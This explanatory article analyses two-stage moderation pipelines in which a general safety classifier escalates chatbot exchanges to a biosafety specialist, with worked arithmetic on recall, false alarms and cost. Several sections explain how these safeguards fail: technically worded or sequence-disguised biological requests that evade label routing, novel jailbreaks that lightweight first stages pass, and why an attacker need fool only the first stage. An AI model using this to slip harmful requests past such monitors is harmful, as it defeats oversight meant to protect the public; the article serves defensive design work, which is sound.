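# Two-Stage Moderation Pipelines: A General Safety Classifier and a Biosafety Specialist

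## What the two classifiers do and why they are put in sequence

Companies that offer AI chatbots check conversations with safety classifiers, which are separate models that estimate whether text is harmful. A two-stage moderation pipeline runs two of them in sequence. The general classifier checks all the text for many kinds of harm, such as hate, self-harm, crime and weapons. The specialist classifier covers one domain, here biological risk, and checks only what the general classifier passes to it. This arrangement is called a cascade, and passing an item to the next classifier is called escalation. Escalation means that a second model checks the item more closely, not that the request is refused.

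A student asks a chatbot what polymerase does in DNA replication, and the chatbot drafts a reply saying that DNA polymerase makes new strands by adding nucleotides. This exchange is the usage example in jang1563's *Constitutional BioGuard v4*, the model card (a data sheet for users) of a small open biosafety classifier that JangKeun Kim publishes under that account name. In a two-stage pipeline, the general classifier reads the question and the draft and finds nothing hateful, criminal or violent. The escalation rule then determines whether the specialist reads them too. Under topic routing, everything about biology escalates, harmless or not, so the specialist reads the exchange and should score it near zero, and the student gets the reply a moment later. Under label routing, an item escalates only if the general classifier returns a particular verdict or harm category. The polymerase exchange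 receives neither, so the reply goes out at once. Under suspicion routing, a classifier that uses little compute scores every item for harm, and only items above a set threshold escalate. The polymerase exchange should score well below it.

The student sees the same reply under all three rules. The rules differ when a dangerous request is worded just as plainly. Topic routing still sends that request to the specialist, while label routing and suspicion routing send it only if the first classifier has detected some sign of harm.

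### From text to score to decision

A safety classifier can check a prompt, an answer, or both. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation, developers can submit a text or an image on its own to the company's free general classifier, or request scores for a prompt and the generated answer together. The classifier returns an overall flag, along with a true-or-false mark and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories.

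Llama Guard 4, a general classifier from Meta, returns its verdict as text. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the first line of output reads "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by a list of the violated categories. One of its fourteen categories covers biological weapons together with chemical, nuclear, radiological and high-yield explosive weapons. When Llama Guard 4 checks an answer, Meta requires the user's question as context, since an answer such as "yes, about twice as much" can't be judged on its own. A model that classifies an answer together with the preceding conversation is called an exchange classifier. BioGuard v4 also takes a question and an answer as a pair, but it returns a single probability that the pair is unsafe.

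A threshold turns such a score into a decision. BioGuard v4 labels a pair UNSAFE at 0.5 or above. A lower threshold would catch more harmful pairs but also flag more harmless ones. A two-stage pipeline has at least two thresholds. A wrong flag at the first stage adds one extra check, while a wrong flag at the second can leave a biologist without an answer, so designers can use a low threshold for escalation and a higher one for blocking. OpenAI advises developers to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocks, and notes that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

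Some cascades escalate only the items that the first classifier scores close to its threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the arithmetic for this variant. If the threshold is 0.5, an item escalates when |s − 0.5| < δ, where s is the first classifier's score and δ is the margin on either side of the threshold. The share of traffic that escalates is therefore the share of scores between 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ, and the first classifier decides the rest. A larger δ means that fewer harmful items are missed, but it takes more compute. The margin has to suit the threshold. Around a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20, which are the borderline cases. A margin of 0.15 escalates everything from 0 to 0.30, and the second stage then takes up most of the running time.

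### Recall, precision and false positive rate

Three ratios describe how well a classifier performs, and counts from a real test can illustrate them. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, from the biotechnology software company LatchBio, reports a test of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open OpenAI model that judges text against a written policy. LatchBio gave the model a biosecurity policy and 73 tasks, of which 33 contained a concealed biological threat and 40 came from legitimate research.

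| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed threats | 8 | 25 | 33 |
| Legitimate research tasks | 11 | 29 | 40 |
| Total | 19 | 54 | 73 |

Recall, the share of threats that the classifier caught, was 24% (8 of 33). The false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flagged, was about 28% (11 of 40). Precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 42% (8 of 19). Unlike the other two measures, precision depends on how common threats are in the traffic. Threats made up almost half of this test but are rare in ordinary use, where the same recall and false positive rate would give far lower precision.

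The model did poorly, flagging legitimate work slightly more often than threats. The test was hard, though, because LatchBio drew it from its own benchmark, in which the threats are often in sequence data rather than in the wording of the request. It was also small, with only 73 tasks. LatchBio ran the same tasks through Shieldstral, a classifier from Mistral that returns a continuous score. The mean score was 0.005 for threats and 0.072 for legitimate tasks. Given a random threat and a random legitimate task, Shieldstral scores the legitimate task higher more often than not. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because it changes how many tasks are flagged but not how they are ranked.

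### Why biology is hard for a general classifier

Much of biology is dual-use. The University of California's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* defines dual-use research as work for legitimate purposes that yields knowledge or products with both beneficial and harmful uses. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives examples. Methods for making vaccines can also be used to engineer viruses, and maps of how a pathogen evolves can help a country prepare or reveal gaps in human immunity. A protocol may read the same in a vaccine laboratory and in an attacker's notes. The harm in hate speech or threats is mostly in the words, but the harm from biological information often depends on who is asking and what they will do next, and a classifier that reads only text has little information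 about either.

SecureBio's benchmark, BioTIER, labels prompts by which users should get an answer. It has 249 prompts that models should refuse for everyone, 144 that they should always answer, and 149 that they should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers. No one can correctly label a prompt in the last group "safe" or "unsafe" without first establishing whether the user is a verified researcher.

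The wording of a request is little help in judging whether it is dangerous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark behind LatchBio's test, contrasts two tasks. The first is a request for help designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, which is part of antivenom research but involves the word "toxin". The second is a request for ordinary help producing a protein. Its text contains no warning sign, and only someone who examines the attached sequence file can tell that the protein is a toxin. Across 16 combinations of AI model and agent software, refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on routine tasks like the first and from 1% to 62% on disguised threats like the second, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had reasoned about the task. The two rates were also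 strongly correlated across systems (0.91), which Wintermute and colleagues take as evidence that both depend on surface text. LatchBio found a similar pattern when it tested open classifiers by themselves. Five of six flagged a malaria-control project, and four of six flagged an Ebola diagnostic test.

BioTIER shows fewer false alarms. Of the 52 models that SecureBio tested, almost all answered almost every harmless question, and even the lowest-scoring model answered 75%. The harmless prompts that models refused were mostly closely related to dangerous topics. Part of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from their prompts, since the routine tasks of Wintermute and colleagues are dual-use by design and full of technical terms, while BioTIER's harmless set includes plain biology. Together, the benchmarks suggest that wrong flags are fairly uncommon on questions like the one about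 polymerase and are concentrated in professional work near the boundary, where a good specialist classifier would be most useful.

Building a biosafety classifier takes people who know biology, so a moderation team that labels thousands of harassment examples cannot simply take on biology as well. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts by hand and approved them by consensus over three rounds, and fourteen specialists wrote the tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes using trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology to create and check the company's evaluation data. It also reports a shortage of qualified testers, because most people skilled at breaking AI safeguards cannot judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and most biologists have no practice in breaking safeguards.

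Such a team also has no agreed standard to copy for which requests to refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave 19 leading models the same biological research prompts and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%.

### Why run them in sequence

The main reason not to have the specialist read everything, even if it is better at biology, is the computing power this would take. OpenAI's internal specialist, Safety Reasoner, is a reasoning model that works through a policy before it gives a verdict. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches, even with smaller classifiers choosing which content the reasoner reviews. The specialist can also add latency, the delay before the user sees an answer. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the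 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists added delay among the drawbacks of trained classifiers. A cascade limits most of the delay to the items that the first classifier escalates.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of putting classifiers in sequence to 2001 work by Viola and Jones on finding objects in images. Their first layer used little computation to reject the great majority of negatives, and later layers spent more on the ambiguous cases. The delivery company DoorDash uses a similar method for its chat, which carries over four million messages a day. Pereira, an engineer at the company, explains in *SafeChat* that a small classifier clears the obviously safe messages and sends fewer than 10% to a large language model. Pereira compares the small classifier to an airport metal detector, which singles out travellers for a closer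 look without declaring them a threat.

A separate specialist also keeps the expert policy in one place. An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples rather than from the policy text, so changing the policy means retraining it. A reasoning specialist takes the policy text as input each time it runs, so biologists can revise the document without changing the rest of the moderation system. However, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, its reasoning model. BioGuard v4 is an ordinary trained classifier, built from a "constitution" of 56 rules in seven categories.

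US policies on dangerous biology change, so a company that borrows its categories from them has reason to want a specialist classifier it can revise without changing its filters for hate or self-harm. The policies themselves govern laboratories and funders, not chatbots. Under the 2012 and 2014 rules, federal oversight covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. A broader policy followed in 2024. On 20 July 2026 the White House approved its replacement, which is set out in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

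The two stages are never fully independent, however, because an upgrade to the general classifier can change what reaches the specialist. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that custom policies built on the model's scores may need recalibration.

### The one-line design, and three meanings of "two-stage"

The BioGuard v4 card summarizes the pipeline as "general safety model -> if bio-like / needs biosafety review -> BioGuard v4". BioGuard v4 can miss harm outside biology, so jang1563 directs users to a general classifier for harassment, self-harm, cyberattacks and other non-biological harms. The card describes BioGuard v4 as a research prototype, not a production safeguard, and the classifier caught only 32% of harmful biology items in one of its own tests.

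That line doesn't specify the most important part, which is the rule for sending content to the specialist. "Bio-like" describes a subject, which means topic routing, while "needs biosafety review" is a judgement about risk, which fits label or suspicion routing better. The slash between them allows either rule, although the two would send very different traffic to the specialist. The general classifiers from OpenAI and Meta both return categories of harm and have no label for harmless biology, so whoever builds the pipeline has to supply the test for "bio-like".

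People use "two-stage" for different kinds of pipeline. In a general-then-specialist pipeline, the second stage covers a narrower range of subjects than the first. In another kind, both stages look for the same harm within one domain, but the second uses more compute and is more accurate. Anthropic's cascade is of this kind. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes a light detector that reads the AI model's internal activity on all traffic and escalates what it flags to a stronger combination of classifiers. One system can fit both descriptions, as OpenAI's does when a fast classifier picks out biology and a slower reasoning model then applies a biology policy.

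A prompt filter followed by an answer filter is a different design, because its stages act at different points in the conversation. jang1563's *constitutional-bioguard-response* is an answer filter that classifies whether an answer delivers harmful content, and a companion classifier screens the question alone. Despite its name, the answer filter is not a biology specialist, since it flagged 85% of harmful biological answers and 83% of other harmful answers.

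The difference matters most when the first stage misses something. In a cascade, the later model reads only what the earlier one escalated, so it can't catch what the first stage missed. An answer filter normally reads whatever the prompt filter let through, so it can still catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. But if the system acts only when both filters flag the exchange, a miss by either one lets the answer through. This is the only way jang1563 recommends using the companion prompt filter.

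## How the errors and costs of two stages combine

A cascade catches a harmful exchange only if the first stage escalates it and the second stage then flags it. The recall of the whole pipeline, R, is therefore a product:

R = r1 × r2|1

Here r1 is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates, and r2|1 is the share of those escalated exchanges that the second stage flags. If the first stage escalates 900 of 1,000 harmful exchanges and the second flags 90% of those, the pipeline catches 810. Even a perfect second stage would catch only 900, because it never receives the other 100. The pipeline's overall recall, R, therefore can't exceed r1.

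That ceiling can be very low. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* found that lightweight text classifiers did well on familiar kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around an AI model's safeguards), but confidently labelled as benign 72% of attacks from sources absent from their training data. The cascade escalated only the cases the lightweight classifier was unsure about, so those attacks never reached the more capable model behind it.

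### Recall when nobody knows how the misses overlap

Developers often test a specialist on harmful items that no first stage has filtered. This measures r2, its recall on all harmful items, which equals r2|1 only if the two stages miss items independently. Even without independence, r1 and r2 put limits on R.

The pipeline loses least when one stage's misses all lie among the other's. Then only the larger set of misses counts, and R equals the smaller of the two recalls. It loses most when the stages have no misses in common, because the losses then add up. So:

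max(0, r1 + r2 − 1) ≤ R ≤ min(r1, r2)

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports recall for both stages of a pipeline that monitors ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. A fast topical classifier, with a recall of 0.960, escalates content about biology to a reasoning monitor, which judges it with a recall of 0.838. If each stage were given 1,000 harmful exchanges, the topical classifier would miss 40 and the monitor would miss 162.

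| Overlap of the misses | Lost | Caught | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 are among the 162 | 162 | 838 | 0.838 |
| Independent | 196 | 804 | 0.804 |
| None in common | 202 | 798 | 0.798 |

The limits are only 0.04 apart. As long as the two recalls add up to at least 1, this gap equals the smaller of the two miss rates, so a first stage that misses very little leaves little uncertainty about the combined recall. If the topical classifier had a recall of 0.60, the combined recall with the same monitor could be anywhere from 0.438 to 0.600.

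The example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't measure how well OpenAI's pipeline performs. OpenAI tested the classifiers on different sets, one resembling ordinary traffic and the other deliberately difficult, so the two recall figures don't describe the same exchanges. The 0.960 is recall on all biology, and harmful biology is a tiny part of that. Recall on that part could be higher, since a detailed question about a pathogen is easy to recognise as biology, or lower if the user has disguised the subject. The monitor's 0.838 probably understates its recall on ordinary harmful requests, because the test set included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

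Recall per exchange also differs from the chance of stopping a person. OpenAI expects that anyone trying to cause severe biological harm would have to question the model persistently over weeks or months. At a recall of 0.804 per exchange, the chance that five harmful exchanges all get through is 0.196⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, if the misses are independent, but they may well not be. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on its cascade, tests against universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on most questions in a domain. A user with such a jailbreak who gets the first question through will probably get the next four through as well.

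### False alarms when harm is rare

False positive rates multiply, as recalls do, because the pipeline flags a harmless exchange only if the first stage escalates it and the second flags it. The resulting rate is small, but it applies to an enormous number of harmless exchanges.

In a hypothetical set of one million exchanges, 2% are about biology and 30 are harmful, all of them about biology. The first stage escalates 96% of the biology exchanges, harmful or not, and nothing else. The specialist flags 83.8% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Only the two recalls, 96% and 83.8%, come from OpenAI, and the rest are assumptions.

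| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 30 | 999,970 | 1,000,000 |
| About biology | 30 | 19,970 | 20,000 |
| Escalated | 29 | 19,171 | 19,200 |
| Flagged by the specialist | 24 | 192 | 216 |

Precision is 24 out of 216, or 11%. If a flag blocks the answer, the pipeline turns away eight harmless requests for every harmful one it stops, even though the specialist is right about 99% of the harmless exchanges it reads. The general formula is:

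precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of all exchanges that are harmful and F is the pipeline's false positive rate. When π is 30 in a million, even a small F outweighs the harmful exchanges. With 3,000 harmful exchanges instead of 30 and the same classifiers, precision would be 94%. To reach 50% with only 30, the specialist would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 800 of the harmless exchanges it reads.

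The first stage still greatly improves precision. Harmful exchanges make up 0.003% of all traffic but 0.15% of what the specialist reads, a fifty-fold increase. If the specialist read all million exchanges and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would produce about 10,000 false flags instead of 192, and would catch 25 harmful exchanges instead of 24. This comparison somewhat overstates the cascade's advantage. A biology specialist should rarely flag a request for a cake recipe, so its false positive rate on general traffic would be well below 1%.

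A real first stage also escalates some exchanges it shouldn't. OpenAI's topical classifier had a precision of 0.737, so about a quarter of what it escalated in testing was not biology. At that precision, the specialist would read about 26,000 exchanges rather than 19,200. If the specialist wrongly flagged 1% of the extra exchanges too, false flags would rise from 192 to about 260 and its precision would fall to 8%.

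Designers can allow for the rarity of harm when they set thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, chose thresholds for its detectors of cyberattack requests by minimising a weighted sum of errors. The weight was 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembled an attack. The low weight on security questions means accepting occasional false alarms for people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, who in a biology pipeline would be biologists.

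### Cost

Let c1 be the cost of running the first stage on one exchange, c2 the cost of running the second, and e the share of exchanges that escalate. Every exchange goes through the first stage and a share e also goes through the second, so the average cost per exchange is:

C = c1 + e × c2

Because harmful traffic is rare, e depends almost entirely on harmless traffic. Under topic routing, e is roughly the share of traffic about biology, and under suspicion routing, it is roughly the first stage's false positive rate.

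In the first version of the Anthropic cascade that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting c2 to 1 gives C = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of that total, which matches the share given in the paper.

By the same formula, this cascade should cost 2.3 times less than running its second stage on everything. But in the paper, the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier it replaced, and the updated second-stage model accounted for a factor of 3, which leaves only about 1.8 for the cascade. Rounding in "a third" and "3x" could explain much of the gap, as could running costs that the formula leaves out.

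The first stage made up 77% of this cascade's cost, so reducing the second stage's cost would have saved little. Halving the escalated share would have cut the total by about 12%, while halving the cost of the first stage would have cut it by 38%. Anthropic replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a light detector that reuses activations the chatbot already computes. A probe's cost is close to zero, so C is roughly e × c2. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, that comes to 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues also report a roughly eightfold reduction. With the probe in place, nearly all the cost is in the second stage, so savings now come from reducing escalation.

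A cascade costs less than running the second stage on everything when c1 + e × c2 < c2, which rearranges to:

e < 1 − c1/c2

If the first stage costs a third as much per exchange as the second, the cascade is cheaper than running the second stage on every exchange as long as fewer than two thirds escalate. A cheaper first stage raises that limit. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, the cheapest fine-tuned transformer classifier cost 45 times as much per request as a support vector machine, a simple statistical classifier. With the support vector machine as the first stage and the transformer as the second, the limit is about 98%. The limit depends only on cost, so a cascade can stay well below it and still miss most of the harm.

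The formula treats all exchanges as equally long, but a classifier's cost grows with the length of the text. Some of Google DeepMind's test prompts were longer than 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). When calculating cost, e should be the share of text that is escalated rather than the share of exchanges.

### Running both classifiers on everything

If a company can afford to run both classifiers on every exchange, it can block whenever either one flags. A harmful exchange then gets through only if both miss it. If the classifiers' separate recalls are r1 and r2, the combined recall is r1 + r2 minus the share of harmful exchanges that both catch, so it lies between max(r1, r2) and min(1, r1 + r2). The false positive rate can rise as high as the sum of the two separate rates.

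This design only works when both classifiers judge harm. Blocking whatever OpenAI's topical classifier marks would block nearly all biology. Even a first stage that does look for harm needs a higher threshold here than in a cascade, because its flags now block answers. Take a small and a large classifier that, at thresholds suitable for blocking, each catch 80% of harmful exchanges and flag 0.1% of harmless ones. The small one costs a third as much as the large one. In the cascade its threshold is lower, so that it escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and 10% of all traffic. With one million exchanges and 30 harmful ones, these assumed rates give:

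| Design | Harmful exchanges caught | False flags | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier alone | 24 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Cascade | 23 to 24 | 1,000 at most | 0.43 |
| Both on everything, block if either flags | 24 to 30 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1.33 |
| Both on everything, scores averaged | depends on the scores | depends on the threshold | 1.33 |

The either-flags design catches up to six more harmful exchanges, at three times the cost of the cascade and with up to twice as many false flags as the large classifier alone. How many more it catches depends on how the two classifiers' misses overlap. It gains most when they miss different exchanges and nothing when they miss the same ones, whereas a cascade has its highest recall when both stages miss the same exchanges.

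An attacker has to deceive both classifiers to get past the either-flags design, but only one to get past a cascade. OpenAI writes that anyone seeking hazardous content from ChatGPT agent would have to get past the model's own refusals and every layer of system protection. An attacker does have to get past both the model and the monitoring system, since either can stop an answer by itself, but doesn't have to deceive both tiers inside the monitoring system, because text that the topical classifier doesn't recognise as biology never reaches the reasoning monitor.

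With averaging, neither classifier decides the outcome alone. Cunningham and colleagues average logits, where the logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If one classifier gives an exchange a 0.9 probability of harm and the other gives it 0.3, the logits are about 2.20 and −0.85. Their mean is 0.67, which corresponds to a probability of 0.66. With a threshold of 0.5, the averaged and either-flags designs both flag the exchange, but a cascade whose second stage gave the 0.3 would let it through.

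In Anthropic's tests on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, averaging the scores of a probe and a fine-tuned language model worked better than averaging those of two fine-tuned language models, although the second pair cost more to run. The probe's scores correlated less with the language model's than the two language models' scores did with each other, so averaging could offset some of each classifier's errors. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the test data itself, which tends to overstate performance, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and language model.

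A cascade can gain this advantage with little extra compute by averaging the two stages' scores only after escalation. Anthropic's later system does this, weighting the probe's logit at 0.55 and the second classifier's at 0.45. The limit R ≤ min(r1, r2) no longer holds, because the second stage doesn't decide alone. The probe's score can lead the pipeline to flag a case that the second classifier would have let through, so the pipeline's recall can exceed r2, though not r1.

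*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes another way to let the first stage's score affect the final decision. A probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and blocks those above an upper one, and a language model decides the rest. If the probe blocks a share b of attacks outright and sends a share m to the language model, which catches a share r of those, recall is b + m × r. On the weighted error measure, the selected probe alone scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model, scored 2.04%. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either. Sending more raised the error again, presumably because Flash then decided cases on which the probe was more often right. The error bars overlapped at most settings, so the small differences between settings are uncertain. There is stronger evidence that a cascade can roughly match the language model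 at a small fraction of its cost.

### From face detection to deferring to a better model

The cascade became a standard method in computer vision, where the objects a program looks for are often as rare as harmful requests are in chat. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones searched images for faces. An image has about 50,000 regions to check and at most a few dozen faces. No simple classifier could accurately separate faces from the other regions, but Viola and Jones could build a very fast one, which they called a pre-filter, that almost never missed a face and wrongly accepted half of the other regions.

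Viola and Jones's full face detector had 38 stages, but an average region went through fewer than two of them. The detector found over 90% of faces and wrongly accepted about one region in a million. Because recalls multiply, the 38 stages need an average recall of 99.7% for the detector to find 90% of faces. Ordinary training minimises total errors, which is a poor fit for stages that must miss very few faces, so they changed the training to penalise a missed face more than a false positive. This halved the finished detector's false positives at a detection rate of 91%.

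All 38 stages looked for faces, and Viola and Jones trained the later ones on regions that the earlier ones had wrongly accepted. A general classifier and a biology specialist usually have different training and different targets, which makes it harder to decide what to escalate. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, work out the best possible rule for a cascade of two models. For an input x, it is best to defer to the second model when:

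P(model 2 is right about x) − P(model 1 is right about x) > c

where c is the cost of running the second model, expressed in the same units as accuracy. Many cascades use a simpler rule and defer whenever the first model's confidence is low. That rule is as good as the best one if the second model is equally reliable on all inputs, because the expected gain then depends only on how likely the first model is to be wrong.

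Jitkrittum and colleagues note that deferring on low confidence can fail when a specialist is not equally reliable on all inputs. Suppose a general classifier has a 60% chance of being right about a borderline insult, and a biology specialist has a 50% chance. The general classifier's confidence is low, so the simple rule escalates the insult to a model that is less likely to be right. Now suppose the general classifier has an 85% chance of being right about a virology protocol, and the specialist has a 95% chance. With c at 0.05, the protocol should be escalated, but the simple rule may keep it back because the general classifier is fairly confident. Topic routing comes closer to the best rule here because it uses the subject of an exchange as a rough guide to where the specialist has an advantage, regardless of the general classifier's confidence.

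Accuracy is a poor target for moderation, though. In the example with 30 harmful exchanges in a million, a classifier that cleared everything would be 99.997% accurate. A moderation pipeline has to weight missed harm more heavily than false alarms, and Jitkrittum and colleagues note that their analysis extends easily to errors with unequal weights.

Nobody can calculate the specialist's advantage on an exchange without running the specialist, which the cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a separate small model to predict the advantage from the input. In their experiments, this worked clearly better than deferring by confidence when the second model was a specialist, when some labels were wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data. This approach is part of a wider line of research called learning to defer, in which a model learns when to hand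 a case to an expert. To train such a model for moderation, a company would need labelled exchanges that both classifiers have judged, including some that its existing rule would never have escalated.

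## Dividing categories between the general model and the specialist

Label routing uses the categories that the general classifier already returns, so it needs no extra model to predict where the specialist would do better. Llama Guard 4, for example, judges the last message of a conversation and, if it is "unsafe", lists a code for each category involved, such as S9 for indiscriminate weapons or S10 for hate. A short program looks up each code in a table written by the pipeline's designers. For S9, the program might send the exchange to the biology specialist; for S10, it might block the answer; and for S6 (specialised advice), it might add a note about seeing a doctor. If the classifier returns "safe", the user gets the answer without a lookup.

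The designers also have to decide whether the specialist can overrule the general classifier. In the usage example in Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the classifier outputs "unsafe" with the code S9. Since S9 covers explosives as well as biological weapons, that question would go to a biology specialist under the table above. BioGuard v4 can miss harm outside biology, so if its "SAFE" were final, an answer that the general classifier had caught could still go out. One remedy is to let the specialist clear only exchanges about biology. Another is to split S9 and give biological weapons their own code. The prompt template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lets developers rewrite the categories this way, although Meta trained the classifier on the combined category.

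### What general classifiers list under weapons or biology

Of six general classifiers, only Llama Guard 4 names biological weapons in its standard categories. The others have, at best, a broader category that would include them. That category is "Violent" in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, and "Dangerous Content" in Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, where the examples are firearms, explosives, terrorism and suicide. IBM lists seven kinds of harm for Granite Guardian 4.1, including violence and unethical behaviour, but none concerns weapons. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built their training data around thirteen kinds of harm in four groups (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses), with none for weapons or biology.

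| Classifier | Harm categories | Label that could trigger the hand-over | What else carries that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | Indiscriminate Weapons (S9) | Chemical, nuclear, radiological and high-yield explosive weapons |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 13 | illicit/violent | Advice on any crime that involves violence or procuring a weapon |
| Qwen3Guard | 9 | Violent | Other weapons, instructions for violence, depictions of violence |
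| ShieldGemma | 4 | Dangerous Content | Firearms, explosives, terrorism, suicide |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 7 | None specific; general harm at most | Everything harmful |
| WildGuard | 13, in training data only | None | Not applicable |

WildGuard can't support a routing table because it doesn't output harm categories. *aiXamine* (2025) describes its output as three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful. With these labels, a designer could only escalate everything flagged as harmful or nothing.

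A broad label routes content poorly even when the classifier applies it correctly. If "illicit/violent" triggers the hand-over, most of what the biology specialist receives will be about guns and assaults. The label is also one of the less accurate ones in OpenAI's classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports each category's AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. It is 0.725 for illicit/violent and 0.747 for illicit, against 0.950 for sexual content. The comparison is rough, because AUPRC also depends on how common each category is in the test data, and the tests date from September 2024.

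For Llama Guard 4, Meta reports a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% on English answers, averaged over the first thirteen categories, but gives no separate figure for S9. If S9 is about average, a pipeline that escalates on S9 would fail to send the specialist about three in ten of the answers that clearly belong in the category.

### The argument against escalating only what looks unsafe

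Label routing has a more basic weakness, which better accuracy on weapons would not remove:

1. The specialist reads only what the general classifier marks unsafe in a listed category.
2. A general classifier marks text unsafe when it recognises harm of a kind it has learned, such as violence or a weapon.
3. Some dangerous biological requests are polite and technical, and mention neither harm nor a weapon.
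4. The general classifier will therefore mark many of these requests safe.
5. So the specialist never reads them, although separating them from ordinary research is what it is for.

Developers' training methods support the claim that general classifiers depend on recognisable harm. The Qwen team used a language model to write training prompts about explosives and told it to include words such as "bomb" and "TNT". The team also paired harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier would not treat "make" as a warning sign. Rao and colleagues likewise added harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Such prompts reduce false alarms, but they also train the classifier to look for an alarming object or purpose. In the disguised tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, the wording reveals neither, and only an attached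 sequence shows that the protein is a toxin.

A classifier can detect biological harm even if it has no category for it. On 343 harmful biological answers, jang1563 measured recalls from 62% for ShieldGemma to 93% for the smallest Qwen3Guard, with WildGuard at 90%. But WildGuard's output is little help for routing, because it doesn't identify the harm as biological. Some of the answers may also have come from the general safety datasets used to train these classifiers, and such datasets probably contain more openly malicious requests than technical ones without obvious malice.

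How much label routing misses therefore depends on who is asking. The two main pathways in OpenAI's threat model are helping novices make and use known biological threats and helping experts do the same. A novice may well name a weapon, which label routing has a fair chance of catching. An expert is more likely to ask narrow technical questions, which label routing is more likely to miss because they resemble ordinary research.

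Label routing also limits the specialist to reducing false alarms. It reads only content that has already been flagged, so it can confirm or remove flags but can't add any. This is somewhat useful to biologists whose questions mention anthrax, but not to a company that buys a specialist to catch more dangerous content.

### Lowering the bar, or asking about biology separately

Defenders of label routing can reply that the general classifier doesn't need high confidence to escalate content. OpenAI's documentation suggests routing by its endpoint's category scores, and even Llama Guard has a usable score. In Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the score is the probability the classifier assigns to "unsafe" as its first word. A designer could set the escalation threshold at 0.05 instead of 0.5.

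Llama Guard lists category codes only after the output "unsafe". At a score of 0.05, its most likely output is "safe", so the program receives a slightly raised score without any indication of whether the possible violation involves weapons, defamation or copyright. The program would have to either escalate every exchange with a raised score or force the classifier to continue as though it had written "unsafe" and read the codes from that output.

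Qwen3Guard already has a middle verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. A pipeline could set a lower bar for escalation by sending both "unsafe" and "controversial" items to the specialist. The Qwen team created the "controversial" label by splitting the training data in two and training a strict and a lenient model on each half. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an item controversial when the two models disagreed.

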